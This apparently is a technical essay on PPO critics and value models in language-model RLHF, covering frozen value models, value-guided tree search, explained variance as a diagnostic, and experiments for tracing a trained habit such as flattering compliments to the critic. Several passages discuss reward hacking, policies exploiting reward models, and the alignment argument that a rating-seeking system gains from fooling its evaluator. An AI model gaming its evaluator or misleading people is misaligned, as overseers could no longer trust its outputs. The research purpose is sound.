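The policy showed little sign of exploiting the value model. When Huang and colleagues reduced the KL penalty to a fifth of its usual strength, Arena-Hard fell from 39.2 to 37.5 and AlpacaEval 2 from 42.6 to 41.7, while MT-Bench rose from 7.7 to 8.5. Severe exploitation should have hurt the scores more. But 10,000 prompts may be too few for exploitation to develop. In Fu and colleagues' preference experiments, PPO began exploiting its reward model after about 10,000 steps.

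There is weaker evidence that the frozen model is more accurate than PPO's critic. Huang and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over an answer and checked how often the better of two answers scored higher. On held-out UltraFeedback answers, with Llama 3 8B, the frozen model was right 68.1% of the time and PPO's critic 60.6%. The frozen model also led on a different preference dataset, by 63.3% to 57.5%. But other models wrote those answers, and PPO's critic learned to predict the results of its own policy. The test measures how well each model fits the data, which the frozen model was trained to do.

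One example from Huang and colleagues suggests that the token values are noisy. The prompt asks whether Beijing, "as an island", is in Asia. One answer begins "Beijing is not an island" and another "Beijing is an island". They point out that "not" gets a high value of 0.21 and the "is" in the wrong answer a low value of −0.62. But both answers start with "Beijing is", which contains no mistake yet, and the same "is" gets −0.26 in the correct answer. Different samples $\tau$ could explain the gap, but then the low value would reflect the sample rather than a mistake in the text. In the correct answer, the value also drops from 0.21 at "not" to −0.46 at "an", although "an" is the natural next word.

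### Searching for text that the critic rates highly

After training, a critic can also help choose among the policy's possible continuations. *Don't throw away your value model!* does this with Monte Carlo tree search. Before each token is chosen, the search explores a tree of continuations, guided by the policy's probabilities and the critic's predictions. It averages the critic's predictions along each branch and favours the token whose branch it visited most often.

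In one test, the policy had to continue a passage with positive or negative sentiment, and a sentiment classifier provided the reward. Search guided by PPO's critic raised the success rate from 52% to 87% for positive text and from 65% to 91% for negative text, so the critic contained useful information that the policy had not fully learned. The critic also guided the search better than the reward model, which reached 81% for positive text, presumably because the critic had learned to judge unfinished text.

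The gain was much smaller for a chatbot trained on human preferences. Search raised the average reward from 1.72 to 1.75, and human judges preferred its answers slightly more often. When the researchers dropped the tree and used only the critic's predictions to choose among the tokens the policy made likely, the reward fell to 0.89. Overrating would produce such a fall, since choosing by a single noisy prediction favours tokens the critic overrates by chance, while tree search averages many predictions and continues to use the policy's probabilities. But the simpler method also ignored those probabilities when choosing among the likely tokens, which could account for part of the fall.

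Sampling 50 complete answers and keeping the one the critic rated highest left the success rate for positive text at 51%. Choosing by the reward model instead raised it to 72%. The critic's poor result probably has a different cause from overrating, though it looks similar. PPO doesn't train the critic on finished answers, so its ratings of them may mean little.

Search can also exploit a narrow reward even if the critic is accurate. Human judges found the negative passages from search more negative than the ordinary policy's, but preferred the ordinary policy's for relevance, by 50% to 30%, and for fluency, by 44% to 34%. The classifier rewarded only sentiment, so a better critic would not have fixed this. In the chatbot test, the search also left out the KL penalty, and the paper warns that leaving it out increases the risk of reward hacking.

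### More search can make the choice worse

Later studies of guided search use mathematics problems with checkable answers. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained value models to predict whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer. At each step, the search kept the partial solutions with the highest predictions and discarded the rest. They measured how often at least one of the final solutions was correct, and compared this with sampling the same number of solutions independently:

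| Problems | Search's lead with 1 solution | Search's lead with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | 11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Hardest level | 7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Hardest level, left out of training | 1.2 points | −32.8 points |

Search did worst on difficult and unfamiliar problems, where a value model is likely to be least accurate. Part of the gap arises because the measure rewards variety, and independent samples vary more than solutions that share their early steps. But Yu and colleagues also found that in 77–89% of failures, the search discarded a partial solution that could still have succeeded. When they increased the number of candidates for the first step, up to 256, the value model's choices improved little and sometimes got worse, even though more problems had a good candidate.

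*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses the same failure for process reward models. A greedy search fails whenever a dead end scores higher than every partial solution that could still succeed. Each extra dead end adds another chance of an overestimate large enough to cause this. Their search keeps a varied set of high-scoring candidates, which improved results by 17–35% on average without retraining any model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) instead lets the search undo earlier choices. Estimating the uncertainty of each prediction seems to be a less reliable remedy. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that this helps little when the value model is poor, and that a confident prediction can still be wrong.

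A bad choice during search spoils only one answer, but training changes the policy's weights to make that choice more likely next time. Even an error in the learned value that rarely misleads a search could therefore gradually lead the policy to make the same bad choice regularly.

### Does a trained policy look for the evaluator's errors?

Some alignment researchers argue more broadly against building an AI system whose aim is a high rating from an evaluator. Such a system has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator wrongly rates highly, because those plans serve its aim as well as good ones do. Similarly, a child who wants to work hard and a child who wants a parent to think they work hard may behave alike at first, but only the second gains from fooling the parent. As that child becomes more capable, the parent needs better judgment to avoid being fooled.

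Critics of the argument reply that trying to give a system the right aims directly has a similar weakness, because developers may give it slightly wrong ones, which a capable system would pursue just as effectively. They also say that an evaluator needn't be perfect, only good enough that the system can't find its mistakes. It might examine the system's reasoning as well as its plans, and improve over time. On this view, the argument applies mainly to simple, fixed evaluators facing a very wide range of plans. Defenders answer that a system with slightly wrong aims is at least not searching for ways to deceive its own judgment.

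The argument is about what a system is trying to do, which its proponents distinguish from using an evaluator to train the system. A policy that learned from a critic's predictions may have picked up habits that the critic overrated, even if the policy doesn't represent the critic or aim for its approval. Tree search is closer to what the argument describes because it explicitly looks for text with high predictions, but it explores only a small set of continuations that are already likely under the policy. DVPO has the fixed evaluator that proponents worry about, and the policy keeps producing new text for it to rate, but none of the DVPO results suggest that the policy was trying to fool it. The statistical problem doesn't require that intention, because training reinforces overrated text whether or not the policy represents the evaluator.

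### Why an ordinary PPO critic is harder to exploit

An ordinary critic keeps learning from rewards on the current policy's answers. If it overrates a phrase, the policy uses the phrase more often. The critic is then trained on more answers whose reward is lower than it predicted, which corrects the error.

Suppose a critic overrates a harmless phrase by 0.3, and training uses lambda 0. If the critic keeps learning and each round of updates removes a fifth of its remaining error, the phrase receives a total of $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$ in undeserved credit over training. With a frozen value model, it would receive 0.3 every round, or 30 after 100 rounds. A higher lambda would further reduce the learning critic's contribution, and at lambda 1 its errors would cancel on average.

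The overestimation in robot control doesn't carry over directly to PPO. DDPG's critic learned from observed rewards too, but its targets also included predictions for actions chosen to maximise those predictions. A PPO critic predicts the average result of the policy's sampled tokens, and if its target is the final reward, the target contains no predictions. When the targets do include the critic's own predictions, PPO doesn't select the highest one.

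This protection is incomplete. A critic with flat predictions may take a long time to learn that one phrase is overrated, and the policy can learn to overuse the phrase in the meantime. Correcting the critic doesn't reverse this. If the phrase has no effect on the reward, its advantage returns to zero, and only the KL penalty pushes the policy back towards its old wording. Underrated text gets less correction than overrated text, because a policy that avoids it rarely produces the answers needed to correct the critic. Refitting the critic also doesn't help with text that the reward model itself overrates.

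Huang and colleagues suggest periodically updating DVPO's value model with new preference data. Alternatively, a reward model could score the current policy's answers, and the value model could be retrained on those scores without new human judgments. But this would bring back a reward model in the training loop and a critic that must be updated as the policy changes, which is much of what DVPO was designed to remove.

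## How can a critic's influence be checked during training?

New rewards correct an ordinary critic only if it learns from them quickly enough. Developers can check this with explained variance, which requires almost no extra computation because training already produces the necessary predictions and rewards. This measure has been tested on games, mathematics and other tasks with automatic checks, so its behaviour with a preference reward model is less certain.

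### Explained variance

Explained variance (EV), or $1 - \text{Var}[R - V]/\text{Var}[R]$, compares the spread of the critic's misses with the spread of the rewards. Suppose four replies to customers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 0.25. Four critics might score them like this:

| Predictions for the four replies | Explained variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
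| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.36 | 0.34 |

The second critic's errors are 0.2, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.2. Their variance is 0.10, so the critic's explained variance is $1 - 0.10/0.25 = 0.6$.

At lambda 1 the miss $R - V$ is also the advantage. A negative explained variance therefore means that the critic makes the advantages noisier than a constant baseline would. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show what determines the sign. Let $S$ be the variance of the true values, $E$ the variance of the critic's errors, and $N$ the average variance in the reward that remains once the text so far is known. Then

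$$\text{EV} = \frac{S - E}{S + N}.$$

The critic helps if its errors vary less than the true values do. The formula also gives the best possible score, which is well below 1 when the outcome is still very uncertain. In the refund example, among replies with the correct first sentence, the true value after the second sentence is 0.2 if that sentence is invented and 0.95 if it is accurate. This gives $S = 0.09$ and $N = 0.07$, so even a perfect critic would score only 0.56 at that point. A score of 0.3 could therefore be poor on one task and close to the maximum on another.

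The result applies to the variance of the advantages. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the noise in the policy's update also depends on the size of each token's gradient, which explained variance does not measure.

### Does a negative value predict trouble?

Pan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 steps. During that time, the policy's gradients were unusually large, and its success rate was low and unstable.

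A weak policy might produce some of this by itself, so they also changed how the critic was used. In one test, they replaced the critic with the batch's average reward for the first 50 steps. In another, they trained the critic alone for 200 steps before the policy began to learn. Both changes made learning faster and steadier, and similar changes helped on FrozenLake.

They then took a trained critic on FrozenLake, added random noise to its predictions and continued training for 150 steps. Values there average about 0.5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. The success rate fell with each increase and collapsed completely at 10. This is good evidence that a noisy critic harms the policy, but it doesn't show that the harm starts at zero explained variance. Rewards in this game have a variance of at most about 0.3, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 already pushes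 explained variance below −2, and the complete collapse came only at a hundred times that noise variance. The noise also had no consistent direction and, at lambda 1, left the average update unchanged, so the test doesn't cover a critic that keeps favouring one kind of text.

Their method, EVPO, acts on the sign. It computes explained variance for each prompt's group of answers, uses the critic as the baseline if the result is positive, and otherwise uses the group's average reward. The table gives each method's best success rate:

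| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

Each test used only 32 cases, sampled 16 times, so EVPO's lead in mathematics is little more than one problem. Its lead on Sokoban is much harder to attribute to chance, although a PPO variant that filters out attempts with little variation in reward reached 45.5% there. Pan and colleagues also tried switching at thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best. With a higher threshold, training went normally at first but collapsed later, when a group average was no longer enough.

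### What explained variance misses

A constant offset doesn't affect explained variance. The third critic in the first table predicts 0.2 less than the second for every reply, and both score 0.6. If it predicted 0.5 less than the second, its average squared error would be 0.35, worse than that of a constant guess, and EVPO would still use it. This error is worth catching because, in Chung and colleagues' experiments, baselines that were too low made policies commit early to whatever they had tried. Logging the average of $R - V$ would reveal the offset.

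A critic can also score well just by telling hard prompts from easy ones. Suppose the policy solves half of its prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.9 at every token for the first kind and 0.1 for the second has an explained variance of $1 - 0.09/0.25 = 0.64$ over the whole batch. Yet this critic offers no more guidance than a group average. Bai and colleagues make the same point about the critic's loss, which falls when the critic learns a prompt's average reward, even if it gives successful and failed answers the same value.

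Computing explained variance within each prompt removes this effect, but the result then depends on where in the answer it is measured. Before the first token, the critic has only the prompt, which is the same for every answer, so even a perfect critic scores zero. Measuring at several points would show whether the critic's predictions improve as the answer goes on. Checking individual rises and falls in those predictions still requires sampled continuations.

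*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) uses explained variance to justify finer credit than that measure can support. The paper credits each segment of a tool-using answer with the change in the critic's prediction, and argues that the sign of this change is more reliable when explained variance is higher. The critics in the paper reached 0.76 and 0.79. But the critic in the example scores 0.64 even though its prediction never changes within an answer. The change can also be accurate when the individual predictions are not, because an error that two predictions share disappears when one is subtracted from the other.

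The measure is least informative when the critic's target contains its own predictions, the problem that Qi and colleagues found. When lambda is 0, a critic that assigns each 300-token answer a random number and repeats it at every position matches 299 of its 300 targets, so it looks nearly perfect.

Explained variance can be high, and correctly measured, even when the policy is bad. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports explained variance above 0.95 late in runs of a PPO variant, after the reward had collapsed. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *T1*, their report on a 122-billion-parameter agent for command-line tasks, that critic calibration "does not guarantee policy improvement". A critic predicts the reward the current policy will get, and a failing policy's reward may be easy to predict. Explained variance can also be high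 when the policy is exploiting the reward model. If the reward model overrates padding, a critic that has learned to expect the extra reward will have a higher explained variance than one that hasn't.

### Mixing the critic with a group average

Venkatraman and colleagues avoid some of these problems with TETHER, which mixes the two baselines instead of switching between them:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b_{\text{group}} + \rho\,V.$$

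Here $b_{\text{group}}$ is the leave-one-out average. After each batch, $\rho$ is fitted to minimize the squared error between the mixture and the actual rewards, so a constant offset counts against the critic. The fitted value is applied only to later batches, which keeps the baseline independent of the answers it is used to score. EVPO instead chooses a batch's baseline from that batch's own rewards, and with few answers per prompt, the sign that determines this choice can easily be wrong by chance.

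Mixing helps when the two baselines make different mistakes. If the error variance is 0.04 for the group average and 0.06 for the critic, and their errors are unrelated, the best $\rho$ is 0.4 and the mixture's error variance is 0.024. Switching between the baselines could do no better than 0.04. But TETHER reacts slowly. It starts training at $\rho = 0$ and gives each new estimate a weight of 5%, so it takes about 14 batches to close half the gap to a new level.

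In tests with 4-billion-parameter models and two or three seeds per task, TETHER earned more reward than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on reasoning puzzles and computer-checked proofs, matched it on predicting programs' inputs and outputs, and earned less on Sudoku.

The ordinary critic did worst on Sudoku, yet TETHER eventually gave the critic more weight there than on any other task. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic became accurate only after its early errors had set the policy back. If so, a check late in training could show an accurate critic and miss the earlier harm. Their explanation doesn't cover why TETHER, which began with the group average, still ended up behind it.

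Li²SAO, the method of Bai and colleagues that starts with group averages and later switches to a critic, applies a stricter test before the switch. It subtracts each group's average reward, so recognising hard prompts doesn't improve the critic's score. The critic must then reach an explained variance above 0.2 and correctly rank more than 65% of pairs of successful and failed answers, for ten steps in a row. Both measurements use the last token, so a critic could pass by recognising whether a finished answer is right, even if its predictions stayed flat over the earlier tokens. Training switches to the critic after 150 steps even if it hasn't passed.

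EVPO, TETHER and Li²SAO all set how much training relies on the critic as a whole. None would detect a critic that predicts well overall but overrates one kind of phrase. When lambda is below 1, that error is the most likely to train a habit into the language model.

### What can text alone reveal about a step?

To find such an error, researchers need to know how much a phrase contributed to the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, defines a step's contribution as the average reward with the step minus the average reward with a stated alternative in its place, given the same starting point and the same policy, scoring and randomness afterwards. If researchers can restore the starting point exactly, running both versions many times gives an unbiased estimate. The alternative has to be stated because the result depends on it, so a compliment may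 look useful compared with an abrupt opening but useless compared with a polite one.

Saved text and rewards may not be enough to tell whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin flip, and a customer-service example works the same way. Suppose an assistant can see each customer's account, but the saved transcripts don't include it. Half the customers have an old complaint on file. The assistant apologises to exactly those customers, and every customer approves of the reply.

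The same transcripts and rewards are consistent with two opposite effects of apologising, so no critic or statistical method can tell from that record which is real. Customers with a complaint may have disapproved without the apology, while the others wouldn't have minded one. Always apologising would then raise approval by 50 points compared with never apologising. Or customers with a complaint may not have needed the apology, and one would have annoyed everyone else. Always apologising would then lower approval by 50 points.

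Ordinary conversation is easier to study than agents that change files or accounts, because the policy chooses its words from the text alone and there is no outside system to restore. Anyone who has the policy can return to any point in a reply and try a different continuation. Zhang warns that feeding the text back in may not exactly recreate the model's internal state, and recommends repeating identical branches to see how much their results differ. Zhang treats the credit a critic assigns to a step as a proxy for that step's contribution until someone compares it with such reruns.

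### Tracing a habit to the critic

Researchers should check what information each model received before attributing a model's bad behavior to the critic. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that preference training made a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Researchers who later examined the paper's code found that, in the reading-comprehension task, the reward model scored answers without access to the story, and the policy received only the story's first few hundred tokens.

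When these researchers supplied the missing story and used a newer policy model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose together with the reward. Removing the story lowered accuracy but didn't bring back the original pattern, so the other changes probably mattered too. The original paper's first author replied that withholding the story was deliberate, to imitate raters with no time to read it. A perfect critic would not have helped, because the reward could not depend on whether an answer was true to the withheld story.

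Suppose an assistant trained with PPO at lambda 0.95 opens 40% of its replies by complimenting the customer's question, up from 5% before training. The reward model may give higher scores to replies with compliments, the critic may overestimate their value, or the policy may have learned the habit by chance.

One test needs no further training. Researchers load the policy and critic from a step when the habit was growing, pick 100 prompts, and write two openings for each, one with a compliment and one that is plain but polite. They sample 256 continuations of each opening and score them with the reward model. Suppose the scores average 0.62 after a compliment and 0.60 after a plain opening, while the critic predicts 0.72 and 0.60. The measured gap is then 0.02, and the critic's predicted gap is 0.12. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.018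 for a single prompt and about 0.002 averaged over all 100.

So the reward model favours compliments by 0.02, and the critic overrates them by a further 0.10. If the overrating lasts for the next 60 tokens, the policy receives $0.10 \times (1-\lambda^{60})$ of it as undeserved credit:

| Source of the compliment's extra credit | Lambda 0.95 | Lambda 0.99 | Lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's preference | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
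| Critic's error | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Total | 0.115 | 0.065 | 0.020 |

At lambda 0.95, more than four fifths of the credit comes from the critic's error. This is strong evidence about one moment in training, but the habit grew over many updates. To see whether it depends on the critic, researchers would have to train again from the same starting policy, with several seeds for each change:

| Change to training | If the critic is responsible | If the reward model is responsible |
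|---|---|---|
| Sampled values replace the critic, lambda still 0.95 | Compliments stay rare | Compliments become common |
| Lambda rises to 1, critic unchanged | Compliments stay rare | Compliments become common |
| Runs with and without the habit exchange critics | The habit tends to follow the critic | Exchanging critics makes little difference |

With the numbers above, the critic and the reward model would both contribute. Compliments might reach 10% at lambda 1 and 40% at 0.95, since the reward model slightly favours them. If they became common in some runs at lambda 1 and stayed rare in others, chance early in training would be the better explanation.

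Each of these changes affects more than the critic's error. Raising lambda makes the updates noisier, and sampled values remove the critic's random errors along with its bias toward compliments. Here too, researchers should compare policies at the same measured reward. An exchanged critic that keeps learning may lose its bias before the policy learns to give compliments, and a frozen critic's predictions go out of date.

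An experiment in *Unlocking the Critic* suggests a more aggressive test. Li and colleagues froze a critic from a mathematics run and continued training the policy with the critic's adjusted value as its only reward. The policy first did better than one trained on the actual rewards, then lost the gain. Using the flattering run's critic this way should exaggerate whatever it overrates. That would make the critic's small preferences easier to spot, although ordinary PPO might never have taught them to the policy.

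### Keeping the critic

Most of these tests need the original critic, which developers seldom release. The critic has no use once training ends, and open model releases normally include only the policy.

Two reports from 2026 describe their critics in some detail. Hou and colleagues used their method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. They give the critic's learning rate, lambda and update schedule and plot its explained variance, but these details come from experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues, who built their own version of the method, note that the original method's pretrained critic and the process for making it are not public.

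For T1, Yang and colleagues trained a critic alongside the 122-billion-parameter policy, starting the critic first and setting its learning rate at 30 times the policy's. They sampled one attempt per task, so the critic was the only baseline and could affect every update. Other papers don't report settings that matter a great deal, such as the lambda in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on reward exploitation.

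Developers could preserve much of the evidence by storing the critic's prediction at every token of 1,000 fixed answers. At 500 tokens per answer, this takes about two megabytes per checkpoint. Those records would show roughly when the critic began to rate compliments more highly. To test a new wording, researchers would still need the critic itself and the policy from the same step, because the critic's predictions are about that policy.
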